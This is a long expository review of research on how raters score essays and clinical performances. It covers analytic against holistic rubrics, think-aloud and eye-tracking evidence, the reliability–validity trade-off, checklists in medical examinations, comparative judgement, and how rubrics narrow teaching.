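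Some language researchers dispute that person-by-task variance is error. They hold that writing ability always depends on the context, so when a student writes good stories and poor letters, the difference in scores is not a measurement error. For some purposes they are clearly right. If a Marine has to be able to set up a helicopter landing zone, the examiner should test that, and it doesn't matter whether the result predicts how well the Marine reads a map. In such cases the inter-rater .71 is closer to the right figure than .30 is. But an examiner who relies on .71 can only report how well a student wrote one particular letter, and most examinations claim to measure writing ability in general.

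## What do raters do when they apply a rubric?

Raters usually form an impression of a piece of work first, then look for scores and rubric wording that match that impression. An analytic rubric makes them consider more of the listed criteria and rely less on their own. But when the wording doesn't suit the work, even trained raters often fall back on their impression and use the rubric to justify it. A rater may instead give a score that seems too harsh because the wording appears to require it.

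### Listening to raters

Most of the evidence comes from think-aloud studies, in which raters say what they are thinking as they read and score. Researchers transcribe the recordings, divide them into separate thoughts and label each one. In the studies that Wolfe (2005) summarises in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, coders noted which quality of the writing each comment concerned, whether it used the rubric's vocabulary, and whether the rater made it during or after reading. For example, one rater stopped after three sentences to point out that "conscience" was misspelled. The coders labelled this a specific comment on mechanics, made during reading and in the rubric's terms.

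Vaughan (1991) used the method with nine raters, who scored six essays holistically. Some based their scores on a first impression, while others concentrated on grammar. When an essay didn't fit the scoring criteria, the raters relied on their own styles of judging.

In *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001) studied which criteria raters would choose for themselves. They asked ten experienced raters, all with backgrounds in teaching English to speakers of other languages, to score 60 essays each from 1 to 6 without a rubric. A typical rater glanced at the length and layout, read the essay while noting errors, ideas and organisation, and then announced a score and summed up the reasons for it. Raters could also mention a score before some of their reasons. One said she would "definitely" give an essay a 6, then considered its surface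 errors, organisation and coherence before giving it a 6.

Another rater, who was giving a single overall score without a rubric, noticed that he always looked at content and organisation before language. He attributed this to three or four years of using the ESL Composition Profile, a well-known analytic rubric. He was still partly following it from memory. Experiments that compare analytic and holistic scoring may therefore understate the difference between them, because experienced raters bring criteria from rubrics they have used before.

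### When raters make up their minds

Wolfe compared raters who agreed with their colleagues to different degrees. From a pool of 60 people scoring stories by tenth-graders on a six-level holistic scale, he selected 12 raters each with high, middling and low agreement. All 36 then scored the same 24 essays aloud.

| | High agreement | Middling | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with other raters (ICC) | .87 | .80 | .74 |
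| Scores announced before finishing an essay, per rater | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Evaluative comments made during reading | 6% | 31% | 24% |
| Evaluative comments made after reading but before scoring | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| Evaluative comments in the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |

The raters with high agreement usually read to the end before they judged anything. All three groups of raters mentioned about three and a half of the four qualities that Wolfe tracked, and they switched between qualities about equally often.

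Telling raters to finish reading the essay before deciding on a score is reasonable advice, but Wolfe's results don't show that it would raise agreement. Raters who already understand the scale well may find it easier to wait. The early decisions also varied a great deal within the two lower groups, so a few hasty raters could account for much of the difference. Wolfe measured proficiency only by agreement with other raters, so the best group may have been better at sharing a standard without being better judges of stories.

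### Fitting the scores to the impression

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied an analytic rubric in a test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. From a pool of 65 raters, he chose four experienced ones who had proved reliable over two years. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts on four criteria: task fulfilment, conventions of presentation, cohesion and organisation, and grammar. They first read each text and formed an overall impression. Then they scored the criteria one at a time, rereading parts of the text and the scale as needed. Sometimes they looked back over the scores and changed one.

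The raters made 3,747 comments while scoring, and 89% of these concerned features that the scale explicitly mentioned. This suggests that the raters followed the scale closely, although some transcripts show otherwise.

One rater felt that a text was too short to deserve a 4, although the scale didn't mention length or the number of ideas. The level 4 description for task fulfilment seemed to fit, and she couldn't explain why she didn't want to choose it. She then looked for a reason to give cohesion a 3 instead. Finally, she lowered her score for presentation from 4 to 3 because of a couple of spelling errors. The text ended up with two 4s and two 3s.

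Anyone reading those scores would think the candidate needed to work on spelling, when the rater's real objection was that the text was short. Her remark about spelling would also count towards the 89%. A rater can therefore talk about the right criteria and still base the score on something else.

Lumley chose texts that had received surprising scores in the real test, so his raters probably struggled more often than they would have in ordinary work. Correlations between pairs of raters' scores still ranged from .71 to .91. Lumley concludes that training and a scale can produce consistent scores even though the scale describes the texts poorly.

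### The same raters with both rubrics

Having the same people use both kinds of rubric is the clearest way to find out what an analytic one changes. In *Variability in ESL Essay Rating Processes* (2010), Khaled Barkaoui did this with 11 novice and 14 experienced raters. They scored 12 essays with one scale while thinking aloud and, after a two-week break, scored the same essays with the other. The analytic scale had five criteria, including organisation, argumentation and grammatical accuracy.

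When raters used the analytic scale rather than the holistic one, they referred more often to the scale and less often to the essay, and they paid attention to all of the analytic criteria. The choice of scale affected their behaviour more than their experience did. It affected novices most, perhaps because experienced raters already have criteria in mind.

Some of this shift was unavoidable, because a rater who has to choose five scores will consult the scale more than a rater who has to choose one, even if both think the same about the essay. The fuller coverage of the criteria is more informative, because it suggests that holistic raters leave some criteria out.

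Barkaoui's earlier *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (2007) found that raters worked in similar ways with both scales. But the study had only four raters, all teachers in Tunisia, who each thought aloud while marking four essays per scale, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Heidari, Ghanbari and Abbasi (2022), in *Raters’ perceptions of rating scales criteria and its effect on the process*, recorded nine Iranian university teachers using a nine-level holistic scale and the analytic ESL Composition Profile. The teachers mixed in criteria of their own and concentrated on content and organisation when using the holistic scale, but kept mostly to the listed criteria when using the analytic one. Heidari and colleagues report that Li and He (2015) also found that raters used fewer criteria of their own when scoring analytically.

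The teachers also reread and hesitated more with the analytic rubric. One chose the lowest level for vocabulary, moved up a level after reading the next description, then returned to the essay, found a misused phrase and moved back down. None of them showed this kind of doubt when giving a holistic score. It is hard to say whether the doubt was useful, because the teacher may have been checking the evidence more carefully or trying to choose between two vague descriptions.

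Three of the nine teachers didn't use the criteria on the scales. The others scored with one scale immediately after the other, so their first judgement probably influenced the second. The paper reports that the two methods produced significantly different scores, but the test compared marks out of 9 with marks out of 100, so this result is meaningless.

Even raters who use every criterion may shift their emphasis from essay to essay. Sahan and Razi found that raters paid most attention to style, grammar and mechanics in weak essays, and to rhetoric and their general impression in strong ones. Low and high totals from the same rubric may therefore reflect somewhat different qualities.

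### Where raters look

Eye-tracking shows which parts of a rubric raters read, without relying on what they report. Winke and Lim (2015) recorded the eye movements of nine trained raters using the ESL Composition Profile, whose criteria are, in order, content, organisation, vocabulary, language use and mechanics. According to Heidari and colleagues, the raters tended to read the criteria in that order. They focused heavily on organisation, on which they also agreed most, and gave the least attention to mechanics, the last criterion.

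Winke and Lim suggested that raters attend more to content and organisation because those criteria come first in the rubric. This is plausible, but mechanics is worth only 5 of the 100 points, while content is worth 30, so a rater in a hurry would be right to spend less time on mechanics wherever it appeared. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to reorder the columns without changing the points. The South Korean experiment changed the order of the criteria, but it measured scores, not where raters looked.

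Eye-tracking cannot show why a rater stares at a description. The rater may find it important or confusing, or may have already decided on a score and want to confirm it. Eye-tracking can also miss a criterion entirely, because an experienced rater may apply it from memory.

### How far to trust the reports

Think-aloud reports leave out some of what raters think. Cumming and colleagues say the reports are often just "glimpses" of the criteria raters used, and those in their study ranged from a sixth of a page to two pages per essay. When Barkaoui interviewed his 25 raters, nine, six of them experienced, said they hadn't been able to voice all their thoughts. Skilled raters may make some judgements too quickly to put into words.

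Thinking aloud can also change the scores. Barkaoui compared his raters' severity when they thought aloud and when they worked silently, and the two measures correlated at .83. Each rater used both scales, which gave 50 comparisons. Ten of them showed a significant change in severity, while chance alone would produce two or three. The silent scoring came first and used different essays, so practice or the essays could explain some of the changes. Most raters believed thinking aloud hadn't affected their scores, but a small change in severity is hard for a rater to notice.

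The effect of thinking aloud matters less for research comparing rubrics if it is the same with both kinds. In Barkaoui's data, its effect on severity didn't differ significantly between the two scales. But a few raters' answers suggested that the scale influenced what they reported and how much. An analytic rubric gives raters a list of things to talk about, so some of the extra attention to criteria in these studies may only reflect raters talking about them more.

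It is harder still to tell whether the reasons raters give actually caused their scores. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, a thesis on spoken English tests, found no obvious relationship between what raters commented on and how they scored. Raters can sincerely comment on a feature that did not affect the score.

Altering essays gives better evidence of what causes raters' scores than having raters think aloud. When Jansen and colleagues added spelling errors to essays, trainee teachers lowered their scores on almost every other criterion as well. If the trainees had been thinking aloud, they would probably have explained those scores by organisation or content, without mentioning spelling. A study could combine the two methods by adding spelling errors to half of the essays and checking whether raters who lower their scores for organisation ever mention spelling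 as they think aloud.

### When the wording decides

Lumley argues that raters use the scale mainly to justify their decisions. That is a good description of the rater who disliked the short text, but it fits another case in his study less well.

In one task, candidates had to enter a competition by describing the house they would like to win. Some instead explained why they deserved to win it. One rater found such a text completely comprehensible, but gave it a 1 for task fulfilment because she noticed that level 1 covered any text "entirely inappropriate" to the context. She gave a second text of the same kind a 1 too, although this seemed rather harsh to her and she thought it should probably get a 2. The wording of the scale seems to have changed her score, since level 2 described texts that related poorly to the context, and she could have chosen it if she had only wanted to justify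 her impression.

It didn't have the same effect on her colleagues. One gave the two texts a 2 and a 3, partly because the second writer had written more. Another saw no problem with the relevance of either text, and the fourth rater objected only to the second text. The raters' training had covered this issue and encouraged them to be tolerant. A rubric can therefore strongly guide individual raters without making them agree.

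Heidari and colleagues' transcripts contain milder examples. One teacher using the holistic scale settled on a 6, read the description of that level, decided the essay's vocabulary was better than described and gave it a 7. Two others reached mechanics, the last criterion on the analytic rubric, realised they hadn't paid attention to it and went back to the essay to form a judgement.

An analytic rubric seems both to guide raters' judgements and to record judgements they have already made. It guides raters most when it draws their attention to something they would have overlooked, or when they treat one phrase as a strict requirement. It mostly records their judgement when they already have a firm opinion of the whole text and several levels could plausibly fit. Raters are likely to have such an opinion before they start scoring, since the most consistent ones read the whole text first. The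 number of criteria on the form is therefore a poor indication of how many separate judgements the rater has made.

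## Can scoring become more reliable and less valid?

Scoring can become more reliable and less valid when examiners get raters to agree by leaving out qualities that are hard to judge, or by making the criteria so alike that the total no longer separates students finely. Disagreement is still a problem, because a score that depends mostly on who gave it is a poor measure of performance. In medical examinations, checklists usually measure expertise about as well as overall ratings do, but they can fail badly when skilled people take shortcuts.

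### What more raters can't fix

When Schipolowski and Böhme found that raters barely agreed about vocabulary, they dropped it from their later analyses. A school that did the same would probably get more reliable totals, but the totals would no longer cover vocabulary. Messick called this kind of omission construct underrepresentation.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how well each score correlates with its target, which might be a student's later success or the average judgement of a large panel of experts. Random error weakens that correlation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much:

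$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of the score} \times \text{reliability of the target}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation we would find if both measurements were free of error. Suppose the target is measured without error, and an examiner can choose between score A, which is reliable but narrow, and score B, which is broader but less reliable.

| | Reliability | True correlation with target | Observed, one rater | Observed, average of three raters |
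|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | .90 | .70 | .66 | .69 |
| Score B | .70 | .90 | .75 | .84 |

With one rater, A correlates with the target at .70 × √.90 = .66 and B at .90 × √.70 = .75. The last column uses the standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ raters whose errors are independent, where $R$ is the reliability of one rater:

$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Three raters raise A's reliability to .96 and B's to .88. B gains much more because most of its error was random. No number of raters could lift A's correlation above .70, which is lower than B's correlation when only one rater scores. An examiner who chose by reliability alone would choose A, which extra raters could barely improve.

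Real targets contain error too, but this lowers both correlations by the same proportion. If the target's reliability is .64, A's correlation falls to .53 and B's to .60.

The formula treats everything that raters consistently agree on as part of the true score. If every rater is impressed by long essays, adding raters makes the score a more precise measure of quality and length together. Reliability rises as the formula predicts, but the score's correlation with quality may hardly change.

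Researchers use the same formula in reverse to correct an observed correlation for random error. Helmer Johnson pointed out in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation* that this can overcorrect. If one version of a writing test asks for a letter and the other for a story, the two versions may correlate weakly because the tasks need somewhat different skills. This lowers the reliability estimate but not the test's correlation with another measure, such as reading, so correcting for the low reliability makes that correlation too high.

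### The attenuation paradox

In Spearman's formula, higher reliability strengthens the observed correlation if the true correlation stays the same. But a change that makes a test more reliable can also change what the total score measures. Past some point, a more reliable test can therefore be less valid, a result Jane Loevinger named the attenuation paradox in 1954.

*What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts Ledyard Tucker's 1946 explanation. If a test's questions are all equally difficult and perfectly reliable, anyone who can answer one can answer them all, so every student scores either zero or full marks. The test is perfectly consistent but sorts students into only two groups.

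The effect shows up in a calculation for ten yes/no questions, each of which half the students pass, if ability follows a normal distribution:

| Reliability of the total | Correlation of the total with ability |
|---|---|
| .66 | .81 |
| .83 | .89 |
| .94 | .90 |
| .98 | .86 |
| 1.00 | .80 |

More consistent questions make the total score more valid until reliability reaches about .9. Beyond that, students bunch at the two ends of the scale and the total becomes less valid. The perfectly reliable test is slightly less valid than the one with a reliability of .66.

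Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that people greatly exaggerated how often this happens in real tests. The ordinary correlation coefficient also assumes a straight-line relationship, and Lord found that using one that allows for curves narrows the range where the paradox occurs but doesn't eliminate it. He thought the basic question was how well a test separates people at the point where a decision has to be made. If an examiner only wants to know who passes, questions of equal difficulty may work well, because the test doesn't need to tell a good student from an excellent one.

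Many test designers ignored the paradox. Harold Gulliksen had described it in 1945, but according to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Loevinger complained that Gulliksen left it out of his own survey of test theory.

Lord was probably right about ordinary multiple-choice tests, whose questions are rarely reliable enough for more reliability to reduce validity. This is more of a risk with essay rubrics, because one rater can give very similar scores on several criteria. In the Western Australian rubric that Humphry and Heldsinger studied, uniform scores bunched students' totals together until a redesign spread them out. The rubric's internal reliability was slightly higher before the redesign than after it.

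### What a list of criteria leaves out

Score A is narrow by assumption, but some critics think every analytic rubric is somewhat narrow. The best-known case is made in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009), which argues that even if nobody made a mistake, analytic and holistic grading would give many pieces of university work different grades, and that the analytic grade would often be wrong.

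His argument starts with the many qualities that can make a piece of writing good. Published rubrics commonly list 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have found more. Any usable rubric therefore omits most of them, and some students' work will be remarkable or weak in a way that the rubric doesn't mention. A longer list wouldn't solve this, because criteria overlap more as they multiply and experts recognise some qualities that they can't put into words.

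Sadler describes a marker who thinks such a piece is brilliant, but it isn't outstanding on every criterion, so the points don't add up to the top grade. Sometimes the marker can name the missing quality, but the university has told students that only the listed criteria count, so using it would break a promise. Many markers quietly raise the criterion scores until the total matches their overall judgement, much as Lumley's raters did. The student then gets a fair grade, but the criterion scores misstate the reasons for it.

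He also proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is complete. Nobody should be able to find or create a piece that is undoubtedly outstanding but doesn't excel on all the criteria, or one that is strong on all of them but isn't very good. A department could try the second half of this test in an afternoon by asking a skilled writer to write the dullest essay that still satisfies the rubric.

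The word "undoubtedly" is the weak point, because Sadler accepts that there is no objective, independent way to check a teacher's judgement of quality. If so, a gap between the overall grade and the criterion total doesn't show which is wrong. The marker may have noticed real originality or may just like the topic. Sadler drew his examples from conversations with academics and was interested in whether such gaps exist, so we can't tell from his paper how common they are.

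Agreement between experts can help show whether criterion scores miss something. Suppose two examiners independently give the same essays overall scores, and their scores correlate at .60. Other raters score the listed criteria, and the criterion total correlates at .70 with each examiner's scores. If the examiners agreed only because of what the total captures, their scores would correlate at .70 × .70 = .49. Instead, after removing what the total explains, their remaining judgements still correlate at about .22. The examiners seem to be noticing something in common that the total misses, which could be an unlisted quality, a listed one that the raters scored badly, or a prejudice the examiners share. If the remaining correlation were zero, it would be hard to defend letting either examiner's extra impression change a grade.

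### Judgement that nobody else shares

Pamela Moss, an education researcher at the University of Michigan, questioned whether agreement between independent scorers should be required. In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), she compared standardised scoring with the way a university appoints a lecturer. Committee members read each candidate's whole file, bring different expertise to it, and argue. They don't score each publication separately and average the results. When two members disagree, they return to the evidence, and the decision may be better for it. Treating their disagreement as error would discard that information and might lead the university to favour evidence that is easier to score.

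Schutz and Moss (2004), in *Reasonable Decisions in Portfolio Assessment*, describe a central dilemma in judging teachers from portfolios: the richer the evidence, the harder it is to get readers to agree about it. Vermont had the same difficulty with pupils' portfolios, and RAND recommended more conventional tasks.

Mislevy, a psychometrician, replied to Moss in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994). He agreed that a judgement can be valid without reliability if reliability means only particular statistics, such as correlations between raters. But he argued that validity does require reliability in the broader sense of evidence credible enough to support the conclusion. A committee that trusts misleading or unrepresentative evidence could appoint the best candidate only by luck.

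Unreliable scoring matters most to the person being judged. A student whose examiner admires dry humour may pass, while a student with an equally good essay and a different examiner may fail. Neither can prepare for this or mount a useful appeal. The examiner's expertise is no comfort to the student who failed if equally expert examiners would have disagreed.

Moss's committee is less arbitrary than a lone examiner because its members have to persuade one another. But a group can also agree because its most senior member spoke first. The obvious check is a reliability study that gives the same file to a second committee and sees whether it reaches the same decision. This kind of study would compare decisions made after discussion, so Moss's objection to scoring every item separately would still stand, but her committee would need evidence that its decisions are reliable.

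Sadler doesn't want a return to traditional holistic grading either. He lists its documented faults. For example, markers may change their standards over a long pile of scripts, judge an average essay harshly after several good ones, or let a student's personality, race or gender affect the grade. He adds that judgements on single criteria probably have some of the same faults.

### Checklists for doctors

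Medical schools have tested the dispute more directly than universities have with essays, because they can compare trainees with people known to have more experience. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a task at each. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist or use a global rating scale to rate how well the candidate performed overall or on a few broad aspects of the task. A global scale with several parts is less holistic than one overall score, but it leaves much more to the examiner's judgment than a checklist does.

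In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, Regehr and colleagues (1998) examined 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. Each resident spent 15 minutes at each of eight stations, operating on models. Two surgeons watched at every station. One completed a checklist for that operation and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating.

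Global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores, with coefficients of .89 after a checklist and .85 without one, against .79 for the checklists. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The results were similar when the researchers used the scores to predict separate evaluations of the finished operations.

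Regehr and colleagues concluded that expert global ratings were the better choice for final examinations. But random error explains most of the gap, so the result doesn't show that the checklists were narrow. If both instruments had measured exactly the same skill with independent errors, Spearman's formula implies that together they would have explained about 68%. They actually explained 71%, and with 53 residents that difference could easily be due to chance.

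In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Medical Expertise* (1999), Brian Hodges and colleagues had medical students, residents and experienced family doctors interview simulated patients. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. Random error can't explain this result, because it pulls a correlation towards zero but can't turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The checklist must have rewarded something that declines with experience.

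The likely reason is that a beginner asks every question on the list, while an experienced doctor thinks of a probable diagnosis early and asks only what would confirm it or rule it out. A checklist gives points for thoroughness, so two examiners can agree perfectly that the doctor never asked about family history, and both will deduct a point for a question the doctor didn't need to ask.

This doesn't seem to be the usual result. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, collected 45 studies, with 1,819 trainees, in which examiners used both methods to assess the same simulated performance. The review pools these average reliabilities:

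| Consistency between | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | .81 | .78 |
| Items on the form | .66 | .92 |
| Stations | .69 | .80 |

Examiners agreed with one another about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings. The large advantage of global ratings in reliability between items may be partly a halo effect. Their advantage between stations can be explained by study design, since nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale at every station but usually a different checklist at each.

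Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at .76 on average. Correcting for disagreement between raters would raise the correlation to about .96, which would mean the two methods measured almost the same thing. That estimate is probably too high, because the same person completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, and errors on one form would have carried over to the other.

In most of the studies, the two methods distinguished between levels of training about equally well. Where they differed, the global rating usually did better. Many studies deliberately included both novices and experts, whom almost any sensible measure can separate, so the review is weaker evidence about candidates of similar ability.

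The findings of Hodges and colleagues are consistent with the review if the harm depends on the task. The review covered simulations with mannequins, practice models and similar devices, mostly for technical skills such as surgery, and Ilgen and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to cognitive or non-technical tasks. A surgeon who skips a step while closing a wound has usually made a mistake, but a doctor who skips a question in an interview may just be working efficiently. A checklist is therefore safest where experts still perform all the steps, and an examiner can check whether they do by scoring a few experts with it before using it on students.

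### Choosing the better of two

If overall judgements capture something valuable but depend too much on the judge, one remedy is to collect many of them and ask each judge for less. Comparative judgement does this by showing a judge two pieces of work and asking which is better. The judge gives no marks, and a statistical model turns many such choices, by many judges, into a scale. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each piece a quality value $\theta$ and assumes that

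$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

If A's value is one unit higher than B's, a judge should prefer A about 73% of the time, or about 88% if the gap is two units. The computer finds the values that best fit all the choices. This model has no term for the rater's severity, unlike the model for rubric scores that Jin and Chiu extended. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess student work* points out that severity doesn't matter when a judge only has to say which piece is better, because a harsh judge is harsh on both.

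The method goes back to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparisons. Its supporters often cite him for the claim that people compare things more accurately than they judge them singly. But Sievers (2023), in *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment?*, notes that Thurstone studied things people could evaluate quickly, such as short statements, and thought his law was harder to apply to very varied things. Five-page essays on different themes are very varied, so the law may be hard to apply to them.

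Researchers usually report the method's reliability as scale separation reliability (SSR):

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated values} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated values}}$$

The SSR estimates how much of the variance between pieces is real rather than measurement error. If the estimated values have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 1, the SSR is .75.

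According to Sievers, a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues linked an SSR of .70 to about 13 comparisons per piece, and .90 to between 26 and 37. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also concluded that SSR reasonably approximates agreement between groups of judges, but that researchers should use a threshold of .80 instead of the customary .70.

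Those figures are less impressive than they look beside the reliability of a single marker, because 13 comparisons of a piece require 13 readings of it. Readers in the 1961 ETS study correlated at only .31, but the average grade from 13 such readers would have a reliability of about .85. The freshmen in that study varied widely in ability, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with those for comparative judgement. Still, much of the reliability of comparative judgement probably comes from the number of readings. A single comparison may be quicker than marking a piece, but it yields less information because a narrow win counts the same as an easy one.

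In Sievers's own experiment, 135 psychology students assessed 30 short essays by analytic scoring, holistic scoring or comparative judgement. Reliability was low to moderate for the first two methods and high for comparative judgement. But she measured the first two with an intraclass correlation and the third with scale separation reliability, and she warns that the two indices may not be comparable.

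Comparing the resulting scores gives better evidence. Heldsinger and Humphry's 2010 study, which found a correlation of .92 with the redesigned Australian rubric, had 20 judges each compare about 100 pairs of scripts. If both scales had a reliability of .94, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be .98. For children's stories, then, a good rubric and a panel's overall preferences produced almost the same ranking, which suggests that what the rubric left out made little difference to most children. It could still have mattered for a few unusual stories, and Sadler's argument is mainly about unusual work.

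### Pairing by earlier results

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little, because the result is usually obvious. Adaptive comparative judgement avoids such comparisons by using early results to pair pieces that seem close in quality. Some of the reported reliabilities are very high. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports .97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners.

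Adaptive pairing can produce high reliability figures even when the judgements are poor. Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin. Half the essays win their first comparison by luck, and the system then pairs winners with winners. An essay that wins again appears to have beaten a strong opponent, so the model raises its estimated quality further. Over several rounds, luck alone spreads the estimates out. If this raises their variance from 4 to 6 while the average squared standard error stays at 1, the SSR rises from .75 to .83, even though the judging has not improved.

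*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) argues that this bias can be more severe than researchers think and may also change how the pieces are ranked. The usual statistical corrections don't remove it. In response to work by Tom Bramley and others on inflated reliability, the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped developing an adaptive system.

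Examiners can avoid relying on SSR by splitting the judges into two groups, giving each group its own pairings and correlating the two scales. If the judges choose at random, the scales won't agree, even if adaptive pairing has exaggerated the spread of scores on each. But the scales will agree very well if all the judges prefer neat handwriting, so examiners also need evidence from outside the panel, such as how well the same students write when they type a response on another topic.

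## Do rubrics narrow what is taught and written?

Teachers shift their lessons towards what a rubric rewards, and scores can rise much faster than the ability they are meant to measure. It is less clear how much of this the rubric causes, because teachers usually also have a stake in the scores. The example papers published with a rubric can matter as much as its wording.

Because any usable rubric leaves out many qualities of good writing, as Sadler argued, teachers who know the rubric in advance may stop teaching those qualities. This is construct narrowing, and a claim that it has happened needs evidence for each of four steps:

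| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The rubric covers only some of the qualities that matter | A comparison of the rubric and its example papers with a fuller account of the skill |
| People care about the score | A record of what depends on it |
| Teaching and writing shift towards the rewarded qualities | Lessons or student work before and after, or under different rubrics |
| Scores rise faster than the wider ability | A second measure that nobody has prepared for |

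The last step can happen even if nobody cheats and students learn something from every lesson. Suppose good writing has four equally important qualities, a rubric lists two of them, and each lesson on a quality raises it by one point. If a teacher divides 40 lessons equally among the four qualities, the rubric score and the wider ability both rise by an average of 10 points per quality. If the teacher spends all 40 lessons on the two listed qualities, the average rubric score rises by 20 points, but the average of all four qualities still rises by only 10. In practice, students probably learn less from the twentieth lesson on a quality than from the tenth, so the class taught only the listed qualities would have the higher score and the lower ability.

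### What Texas accepted as elaboration

George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, studied the writing tests of Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. He described the study in *The Testing Trap* (2002) and *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (2003). The study involved more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators in six districts of each state. Hillocks and his assistants also examined the scoring guides and the example papers that illustrate each score.

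One Texas task asked students to write to their senator about whether all teenagers should do a year of unpaid community service after high school. The scoring guide defined elaboration as developing ideas "clearly, logically, and completely", which few teachers would object to. But the main fact in its example of a "fully elaborated" reason was that the writer paid $350 a month for a Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance. Most of the example consisted of unsupported claims that graduates would forget what they had learned, that their college grades would suffer, and that some had to help their parents with bills.

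A top-scoring paper on the same question contradicted itself. The student wrote that a three-month summer was too short to forget valuable schoolwork, and then that personal experience showed how easy it was to forget material over one. The official comment credited the paper with "convincing evidence".

The Texas examples set a lower standard than the criteria did, so comparing the criteria with a textbook account of argument would have missed the problem. Teachers could see from the examples that a student needed more reasons but not better ones. Many teachers told the researchers that elaboration was the most important criterion for passing. One supervisor said she walked around during the exam encouraging students to write more, which was illegal.

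Hillocks concludes that simply adding material would probably raise a paper's score. He infers this from the guide, the examples and the interviews, without measuring how strongly scores correlated with length.

### The five-paragraph essay

In the interviews, people in some states described teaching a formula, usually the five-paragraph essay, much more often than people in others. Education Week (2001) describes this essay as an introduction, three paragraphs that each develop one point, and a conclusion.

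| State | How students wrote | Reported formulaic teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 40 minutes, with no information about the topic | 72% |
| Texas | Up to a day, with no information about the topic | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio built over a year or more, on topics students chose | 6% |
| New York | Four essays in eleventh grade, three of them about texts supplied in the test | 5% |

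One primary school in Illinois or Texas considered preparing kindergarten children for the formula by teaching them to say they had three reasons for something.

High stakes alone can't explain these differences. Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, where formulaic teaching was more common. Kentucky attached rewards and sanctions to schools' results, yet few of its teachers mentioned a formula. The kind of task probably matters a good deal. A student who has 40 minutes and no facts about the topic can't offer much evidence, so memorising a structure for opinions is a sensible way to prepare.

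ASCD's *The Negative Impact of Testing Writing Skills* cites Hillocks among others as solid evidence that high-stakes standardised testing harms reading and writing instruction and student achievement. His interviews support the claim about instruction better than the one about achievement, which they didn't measure. The Illinois result also suggests that testing can harm instruction even without high stakes, although teachers there still felt pressure to raise their schools' scores.

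The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubric either, because the states' tests also differed in time, topics and source material. The percentages come from interviews, not from observing lessons, and they don't show how common the formula was before the tests began.

Hillocks also advised a suburban Chicago high school that used a very different scoring guide. Ninth-graders spent five or six weeks learning to argue from evidence. Before and after the course, they wrote about security at a school or shopping mall, using tables of figures and a page of statements from people involved. Raters looked for relevant evidence, explanations of why it supported the claim, and replies to objections. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

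This suggests that a rubric can also steer students towards using evidence, if the task provides some. But the course taught what the scoring guide rewarded, and Hillocks reports no comparison group, so the gain is open to some of the same doubts as the rising scores in Texas.

### Seven criteria in Vermont

Vermont's mathematics portfolios come closer to showing what a rubric does before the stakes are high. *Portfolio-Driven Reform* (Stecher and Mitchell, 1995) surveyed 20 fourth-grade teachers and interviewed them by telephone. The teachers came from a random sample of schools, drawn from four groups with different test results.

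Raters scored each piece of students' mathematics work on seven criteria. Almost all the teachers said the rubric influenced which problem-solving skills they taught, and the seven skills they mentioned most often were all in it. One teacher told the researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Teachers also rejected otherwise useful problems if students' work on them couldn't be scored on all seven criteria.

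Some of the criteria encouraged odd behaviour. To earn the top score for understanding a problem, a child had to identify special factors before starting it, so noticing one halfway through wasn't enough. Another criterion rewarded children for extending their solution to a more complicated situation, which a couple of teachers thought was unnatural for children of that age.

Lessons in Vermont seem to have become broader after the state introduced portfolios, though they still left out parts of problem solving that the rubric didn't cover. Problem solving and mathematical communication had not been prominent in lessons before then, and teachers said they now spent much more time on problem solving.

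Forty percent of the teachers struggled to define problem solving and relied on the rubric's terms or on features of particular tasks. Stecher and Mitchell worried that gaps in teachers' understanding made them depend more on the rubric. If so, training teachers in the subject might reduce narrowing more than rewriting the criteria would.

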